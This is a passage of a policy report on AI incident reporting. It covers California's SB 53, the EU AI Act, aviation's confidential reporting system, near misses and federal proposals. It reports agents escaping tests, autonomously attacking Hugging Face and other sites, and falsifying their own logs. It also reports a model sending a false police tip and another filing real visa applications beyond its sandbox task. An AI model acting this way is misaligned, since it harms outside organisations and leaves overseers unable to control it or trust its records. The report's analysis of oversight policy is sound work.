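Haiku models are the smallest that Anthropic sells, so SB 53's computing threshold might have excluded the Philadelphia incident even if the tip had led to an injury. If the police had believed the tip and arrested an innocent person, the law would not have required a report, because an arrest is not a bodily injury.

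A lower threshold alone would not have shortened these delays, because SB 53's deadline runs from the day the developer discovers an incident. In Philadelphia, part of the two months passed before Anthropic noticed what its model had done. LawAI therefore proposes requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

The victims also might not have heard sooner, because SB 53 does not require a developer to tell the people or organisations that its model has harmed. California may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Australia would have had to rely on the federal government to pass on the news. Philadelphia's police would have had to rely on the federal government too, unless California read "state agencies" broadly enough to include them. European data-protection law is better designed, because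 it requires a company to warn customers directly if a breach puts them at high risk. An AI law could similarly require a developer to warn any organisation whose systems its model has entered.

### Was the threshold too high?

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the law's narrow scope, telling Mission Local that it was never meant to make AI companies report all their cyber-security incidents. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for addressing demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms, and so leaving companies room to experiment. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

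On this view, the threshold worked as intended. The attack on Hugging Face was a serious intrusion but nowhere near a catastrophe, and the public found out about it anyway. An office that received a report whenever an agent did something odd might overlook the serious ones. Europe's data-protection authorities already receive far more breach notices than they can investigate.

The opposite view is that the law misses the most useful warnings. The legislature wrote that incident reports should help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. Such capabilities emerged in the summer of 2026, but the reporting duty did not apply. By contrast, a disaster that killed more than 50 people would be in the news long before a 15-day deadline expired. A report would help to explain it but would come too late to serve as a warning. Singer, Bateman and colleagues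 also conclude that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

The second view is more convincing, because a flood of reports is unlikely. The governor's office refers to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped tests and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. Most of the law's duties apply to only a few large companies. Even a hundred reports a year would be about two a week, which a small team could read. The Reason Foundation's preference for demonstrated risks also supports wider reporting now, since the attack on Hugging Face actually happened.

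Voluntary disclosure is a weak substitute for a legal duty. OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face incident, but Australia waited about three months to hear about the Medicare incident. According to Mission Local, only reporting by Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

The Philadelphia tip is a better argument for keeping some threshold. A state emergency office has little use for an urgent report about one message that went to spam. It would learn more from a periodic summary of how often a developer's models act on real websites without permission.

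SB 53's existing summaries of risks from internal use may not show this. LawAI points out that developers choose which assessments to carry out, so they can limit what the state learns by looking less closely.

### California's response

In August, OpenAI said that California should amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", as reported by Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI had opposed the law before it passed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. A company that has just suffered a public failure has a reason to support regulation, and a commercial reason to want its competitors to report their failures.

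California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the attack. He can investigate even though OpenAI did not have to report the incident. He can use his general powers, and SB 53 separately prohibits a large developer from violating its own safety framework or making misleading statements about it.

On 18 September, Governor Newsom signed an order asking state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asks about extending the definition of critical safety incidents to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that companies had recently disclosed. It also asks about a "kill switch" for frontier models. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the order revives parts of the bill Newsom vetoed two years earlier.

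LawAI responded with detailed amendments. Developers would have to report four kinds of event whenever they occurred, whether or not anyone suffered harm:

- unauthorised access to unreleased model weights, or changing or copying them without permission
- a model's circumvention of its developer's controls
- a cyberattack that a model carries out autonomously
- damage to critical infrastructure or disruption of it

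A developer can usually tell from its records whether one of these events has happened, and it does not have to decide whether the event has increased the risk of a catastrophe. This makes evasion harder and protects an honest developer from a penalty for a reasonable mistake about risk.

LawAI would also apply the duty to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including small, internal and unfinished ones. The Office of Emergency Services could add new kinds of incident by regulation, without waiting for the legislature. The proposals also cover near misses and include powers to investigate.

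These amendments would clearly have covered the Hugging Face attack. They would probably also have covered the breach of the Medicare portal and the RubyGems packages that tried to steal credentials, since both look like autonomous cyberattacks. The Philadelphia tip would have been reportable only if Claude had got around Anthropic's controls to send it, or if Anthropic considered it important for public safety. That seems about the right scope for required reporting.

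The state published its own recommendations on 18 November. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a release from the governor's office, they would expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. They would also have the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing. These are only recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

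Legislators are preparing their own changes for 2027. According to *Is one death from AI too many?* (La, 2026), they want to require companies to disclose when they lose control of AI agents, and one lawmaker wants the law to set a threshold of a single death.

Lowering the threshold from 50 deaths to one would not directly have made any of the four incidents reportable, because nobody is known to have died in them. Loss of control is already reportable if it causes a single injury. If the lower threshold also applied to the definition of catastrophic risk, deception would be reportable when it showed a materially increased risk of one death, which is much easier to argue about agents that can break into other organisations' computers. More safety employees who report dangers would also be protected, because their protection depends on the same definition. But a duty to report any loss of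 control would be simpler and more certain.

### The Commission's response

The European Commission may soon test its broad reading of the Act. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to a Euronews report cited in The Next Web's "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports" (October 2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, according to Reuters (December 2026). The Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

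The companies could argue, as some lawyers do, that the Act's exemption for research covers internal tests. LawAI replies that the Act itself requires developers of the most capable models to test them, including with simulated attacks, so testing can hardly fall outside it. The companies could also point out that the Commission gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026, after all four incidents, although the reporting duty has applied since August 2025.

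LawAI wants the Commission to amend its guidelines now to state that attacks by a model count as incidents and to define when a near miss does. It also wants developers to have to report internal models that act within the EU, although it is unsure the Act can support that. It suggests rewarding openness, for example by treating a developer that reports all its incidents as acting in good faith. OpenAI has called for common global standards on incident reporting, and the Act already allows the EU to share some of the information it receives with American authorities.

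### No published count

No authority has yet published the number of AI incident reports it has received. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised summary each year, and the first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's list of required reports (*Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). New York and Illinois will only begin to receive reports that day. In Europe, OpenAI's notice about Hugging Face is public only because the company disclosed it.

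California's first count of reported incidents could well be zero. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A zero would not show whether developers are complying, because it could mean that no incident met the threshold, or that a developer had one that did but decided it did not count and did not report it.

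## What makes incident reports lead to safer systems?

Incident reports prevent harm only if somebody finds the cause and other people act on it. Companies tend to withhold reports that an authority can use to punish them, but if authorities use reports only for learning, nobody is held accountable for the harm. Aviation deals with this by having NASA collect confidential reports, an independent board investigate accidents, and the regulator impose penalties. AI has no similar arrangement. Public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on news stories, and laws that count only single events as incidents miss harms that build up slowly across many users. In late 2026 members of Congress proposed a federal investigation board, but none exists yet.

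### Learning or accountability

Suppose an engineer at an AI company accidentally switches off a safety filter for an hour and nobody gets hurt. If the authority that receives incident reports also fines companies, her managers have a reason to keep quiet, and other companies will not learn how easy the mistake is to make. If the authority never punishes anyone, she will probably report it. But a company that switched off the filter on purpose to save money could file the same report and continue without penalty.

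Wei and Heim examined this choice in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe a reporting system by seven design choices, which the table shows for aviation's confidential reporting system and California's SB 53.

| Design choice | Options | Aviation Safety Reporting System | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
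| Goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Some of each: it warns the state, which can seek fines from developers that fail to report |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, outsiders or governments | Mostly pilots and other aviation staff, to NASA | Developers and members of the public, to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety | Safety and security |
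| How far the danger has gone | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss or harm | Anything short of an accident | Almost only harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory for developers |
| Identity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, then deleted | Confidential |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | NASA shares warnings and anonymised reports | The state may share reports with other authorities and publishes a yearly summary |

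Systems that pursue both goals are rare because the goals call for opposite designs. Deleting names, for example, encourages people to be candid but prevents an inspector from asking them further questions. Regulators usually run the mandatory systems, while agencies with no power to punish tend to run those meant for learning. The study shows which designs are common and why, but does not measure which prevents the most accidents.

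Accountability can also make people safer. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1 per cent on average. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent. A company that fears punishment will use any gap in the definition of a reportable incident, so a punitive system must define those incidents precisely.

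### What several channels add

Collisions between birds and commercial aircraft show how much a second source of reports can add. According to a 2015 study by Dolbeer, which Wei and Heim cite, the aviation regulator, the FAA, learns of an estimated 91 per cent of these strikes. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Staff of the FAA's air-traffic branch supplied 7 per cent of all the reports, covering strikes that the database would otherwise have missed, and added details to another 7 per cent.

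An AI developer should not expect 91 per cent of incidents to be reported. A bird strike is rarely the pilot's fault and often leaves a dent or feathers, whereas a chatbot's bad advice may leave no trace outside the conversation, and reporting it may embarrass the company.

People also tend to complain to whoever sold them a product. In a European Commission poll, 81 per cent of consumers who reported a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26 per cent told the manufacturer and 10 per cent told a government agency. A public hotline for AI incidents would therefore miss most complaints unless deployers had to pass them on.

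### Aviation's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which does not regulate airlines, took over the collection of reports in 1976. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works as follows:

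1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or member of the cabin crew sends NASA a description of what went wrong. The form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details.
2. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the reporter to ask questions.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter, keeping no copy. It also removes other details that could identify the people involved.
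4. If the report reveals a hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA alerts whoever can correct it. The anonymised report can go into a public database.

A federal regulation forbids the FAA to use these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. NASA passes reports of those on with the names attached. The FAA can still learn of a violation in another way, for example from radar that shows an aircraft at the wrong altitude. In that case the pilot can produce the stamped strip. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if four conditions hold:

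- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

Wei and Heim call this system the gold standard of voluntary reporting. They report that it has received more than two million reports and revealed hazards that no other source had. They credit its success to NASA's independence, the protection from punishment and the FAA's early work to win over the industry.

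The same design has had much less success on the railways. NASA also runs a confidential system for reporting close calls there, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies had joined by 2022, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be much keener to join such a system. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Their employees also have almost no unions, and unions help to run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes.

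### Investigators with and without legal powers

A confidential report contains one person's account, which is not enough to explain a crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States. By statute, it can enter an accident site, examine wreckage and records, and subpoena witnesses. It invites the airline, the manufacturer and the unions to contribute their expertise but keeps out lawyers and insurers.

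The US National Transportation Safety Board cannot fine anyone or order a change. It publishes the probable cause of each accident and makes recommendations, which the Transportation Secretary must answer within 90 days. People suing for damages may not use the board's report as evidence, though they can use the facts its investigators collected. Wei and Heim write that companies cooperate partly because taking part in an investigation gives them access to information about the accident.

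The US government set up a similar investigator for cyber-security, but without the same legal powers. An executive order of May 2021 created the Cyber Safety Review Board, made up of federal officials and experts from private companies. It could ask companies for information but could not subpoena them. In 2023 the Biden administration asked Congress to establish the board in law and give it limited subpoena power, but Congress did not.

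The board still did useful work. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into its customers' email, and criticised the company's security culture. Microsoft had co-operated with the review voluntarily. But the board never published a review of the SolarWinds attack, although the executive order required that to be its first review. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members, who were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies at the time.

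No official could abolish the NTSB that way, because Congress created it by law. But a statute does not fully protect a board from politics. President Trump removed NTSB member Alvin Brown in May 2025.

### Near misses

The United crew's escape in 1974 was a near miss. Near misses are much more common than accidents, so they provide more chances to find a fault. In one hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, about 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18 per cent caused minor or temporary harm and less than 1 per cent caused major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 for every harmful event. Nobody knows the ratio for AI, but if it were similar, a reporting law that covered only harmful events could miss 300 of every 301 chances to learn.

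*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses, and found that the main definitions disagree about whether near misses count. Suppose a hospital's AI system suggests ten times the right dose of a drug and a pharmacist notices in time. The AI Incident Database would accept a report, because its definition includes "near harm". The OECD's definition of an incident and the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident both require actual harm. Another database, the AIAAIC Repository, includes potential harm, but only if the event becomes public. Counts based on these definitions are therefore not comparable.

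### What public AI databases show

The AI Incident Database takes submissions from anyone, and its editors group reports about the same event. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches the news for reports of harm. Both cover events such as fatal crashes of automated cars, frauds using cloned voices and wrongful arrests after a false match by face-recognition software. A company planning to use AI for a new purpose can search these databases to see what has gone wrong elsewhere.

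Public incident databases are much less useful for measuring risk. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports that the number of incidents in the OECD's monitor rose by almost 50 per cent between April and October 2025. AI may have caused more harm in those months, but more people were also using it and more journalists were writing about it. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that people trust aviation because the government knows how safe flying is per mile. Public databases have no comparable figure for how much people use each AI system.

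They also rarely explain why a system failed. A news story may report that a chatbot gave dangerous advice without identifying the model version. Incidents inside a company do not appear unless somebody tells the public. According to Wei and Heim, most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, which has little access to company records.

### Mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports

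Dixon and Frase propose combining three kinds of report. They found that existing schemes in healthcare, transport and cyber-security, like those for AI, typically relied on only one or two kinds. They also found that each kind has limits on its own. Voluntary reporting in healthcare, for example, led to missed incidents and data that nobody could compare. In their scheme, companies would have to report certain serious incidents to an authority. Companies and individuals could also report other events voluntarily, following clear guidelines. Members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups would have an easy way to report what they had seen.

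In the hospital example, the law might not require the hospital to report an error that hurt nobody. The pharmacist could report it voluntarily, and a patient at another hospital might complain about a similar dose. An analyst who saw both reports could warn every hospital that uses the software.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes that one federal authority set minimum requirements for incident reporting, such as the facts that every report must contain, which other agencies could adapt to their own fields. It also recommends an independent agency to investigate the most significant incidents.

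Three channels would produce duplicate reports, and people might not know which one to use. One possible solution is a single contact point like the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of oil spills, railway accidents and other emergencies and forwards each to the right agency.

California already has part of this system, because SB 53 lets members of the public report to the same office that developers report to. But that channel is meant for critical safety incidents, and the pharmacist's near miss would not qualify.

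Developers have also started to share information with each other. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities related to national security and public safety. It found that how the companies use the agreement is unclear. Such sharing can warn competitors quickly, but it does not inform the public.

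### Harms that never form one incident

Some harms would not appear in any of the three kinds of report because no single event is serious enough to report. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, drew up eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten cases. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events, such as a state-sponsored cyber-attack, but less well for harms spread thinly over many people.

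In one case, users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. Under a law that treats each image as a separate incident, perhaps none would be severe enough to report. The case met the criteria for severity only after the researchers grouped the images by their common cause. EU law already requires banks to group related computer failures in this way.

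Psychological harm is harder still, because it has no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of severe mental distress such as psychosis or mania. The figure does not show that ChatGPT caused the distress, since some people in any large population are mentally ill. But if the share rose sharply after an update, the update would be a plausible cause.

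Gomez and colleagues therefore propose monitoring such harms as banks monitor fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and raises an alarm when losses exceed a set limit. Developers would first have to agree on what to measure, then measure it continuously and report any rise above the limit. If the normal rate of distress were 70 users in 100,000 and the law allowed a rise of one-fifth, a developer would have to report once the rate passed 84. On OpenAI's figures, that rise would mean about 100,000 more people in distress.

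This method detects a change better than a constant harm. If a chatbot had been making people ill since its launch, the damage would already be part of the normal rate. Comparing several companies' products would help, but only if they all measured distress the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic currently use different categories, so their figures are not comparable. Somebody other than the company also has to set the limit, because the company has a reason to set it high.

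### The evidence an investigator would need

A crash investigator can start with the wreckage and the flight recorder, but an AI investigator depends on digital records that may be split among several organisations. Bloomberg Government reports that an AI agent bought eggs for a user who had only asked it to check prices. The table shows what an investigator would need in order to explain even this small error.

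| Evidence | What it would reveal | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Whether the wording could have meant "buy" | The user and the deployer |
| The deployer's standing instructions and permissions | Whether the agent could pay without asking first | The deployer |
| The log of the agent's actions | At which step it went from looking to buying | The deployer, the developer or both |
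| The exact model version and its safeguards | Whether other users face the same fault | The developer |
| Records of recent changes and approvals | Whether somebody had removed a confirmation step | Whoever made the change |
| Similar complaints | Whether the error keeps happening | Mostly the developer and deployer |

Companies may delete these records before an investigator asks for them, so a reporting law needs to specify what they must keep and for how long. The logs also have to be stored where the agent can't alter them, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 falsified parts of their logs.

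Keeping all chatbot logs would threaten users' privacy, because the logs contain their secrets. Sidhu and colleagues warn that removing names may not be enough, since attackers can sometimes work out who the data is about. A law could limit the danger by requiring companies to delete ordinary logs after a short period and keep only those connected with an incident. But a slow harm can take months to notice, and by then the early logs would be gone.

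Automated monitoring will not catch every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. A company therefore needs to preserve evidence when a customer complains, even if its own monitors have detected nothing.

### Would immunity protect reckless companies?

Candid reports are risky for a company. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a report explaining what failed and what engineers knew at the time would also help a prosecutor or an injured person's lawyer. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Bloomberg Government that a federal incident database could lead to lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants such a database, replied that taking part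 would help a company show that it had acted reasonably. That is true of a company that fixed the problem, but a written record would hurt a company that knew of a danger and did nothing.

Regulators could encourage companies to report incidents by protecting those that do, as the FAA protects pilots. Critics object that immunity would shelter reckless companies. For example, a developer could skip its safety tests and, when something went wrong, report it to avoid a fine. The comparison with pilots is also imperfect because a pilot can die from their own mistake, while a company may profit from cutting corners.

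Supporters can reply that the law could exclude gross negligence (extreme carelessness) as well as deliberate violations. Aviation also has a precedent for companies, a separate FAA programme that lets an airline avoid a fine by disclosing a violation before the agency learns of it. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the airline must stop it immediately and prevent it from happening again. A developer that had knowingly skipped its tests would not qualify under these conditions, because its violation would have been deliberate.

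If immunity excludes gross negligence, a company that fears it was grossly negligent will probably stay silent. But it would probably have hidden such conduct under any voluntary scheme, and an authority can find it through mandatory reports and whistleblowers. Fairness to victims is the stronger reason to limit immunity. Wei and Heim find wide agreement that people who report their own near misses should not suffer for it, since nobody was hurt. The case for waiving compensation is much weaker when somebody was.

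The best compromise would be to waive fines for near misses that a company reports promptly and then fixes, while still letting injured people sue. Courts could treat the reports as they treat the NTSB's, excluding the analysis from evidence but admitting the underlying facts. Engineers could then write frankly about causes, and the company could not hide its logs by attaching them to a report.

Companies should also have to report incidents to receive any protection. Cybersecurity Dive's *Policy & Regulation* (2026) reports that a White House task force said in November companies deserve liability relief for AI-fuelled cyber-attacks. If Congress granted this relief without asking for incident reports in return, it would give up one of its best ways to get them.

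### Federal plans in late 2026

The US government began to build an incident-reporting process in October 2026. Hoefer writes that Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the real State Department website when it was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form. Nobody processed the applications. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing the process. Congress has not passed a law requiring this. The War Department also buys AI, so some developers may hesitate to describe their failures to a customer.

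That same month, the agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents. It uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for such systems. It defines a control incident as an agent taking significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition excludes actions that an attacker has tricked the agent into taking. The visa applications appear to fit, although they did no known harm.

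Under the practices, companies should preserve evidence, notify the government and warn affected parties. Hoefer adds that the practices define near misses separately and provide channels for reporting them to the three agencies. This is the closest the United States has come to a near-miss system for AI. NIST, the federal standards institute, would be a natural counterpart to NASA because it has no power to regulate AI companies. But the practices offer no immunity, so companies have less reason to report than pilots do. Much of the detail is also unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

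Several bills in Congress would go further. Senator Mark Warner introduced one in July to improve the tracking of AI security and safety incidents, but the American Institute of Physics page *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists no co-sponsors. Another would require developers to report incidents and preserve forensic records, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

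A September bill from Democratic Senator Ed Markey proposes the closest equivalent to the NTSB for AI. Johnson (2026) reports in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* that the bill would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations with the power to subpoena witnesses. Like the NTSB, the board would have five members with five-year terms, no more than three of them from one party, and would not assign legal fault. It would employ engineers and forensic experts and could investigate near misses. AI companies now decide what outside investigators may examine and for how long, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face.

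The board would review only attacks by AI agents that affect federal computer systems or critical infrastructure, so it is unclear whether it could have investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Harms that don't involve an attack, such as a wrong dose in a hospital or a slow rise in mental distress, would mostly fall outside its scope.

In November, members of both parties proposed a bill to create a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Support from both parties improves the bill's chances of passing, but little time remains before the current Congress ends.
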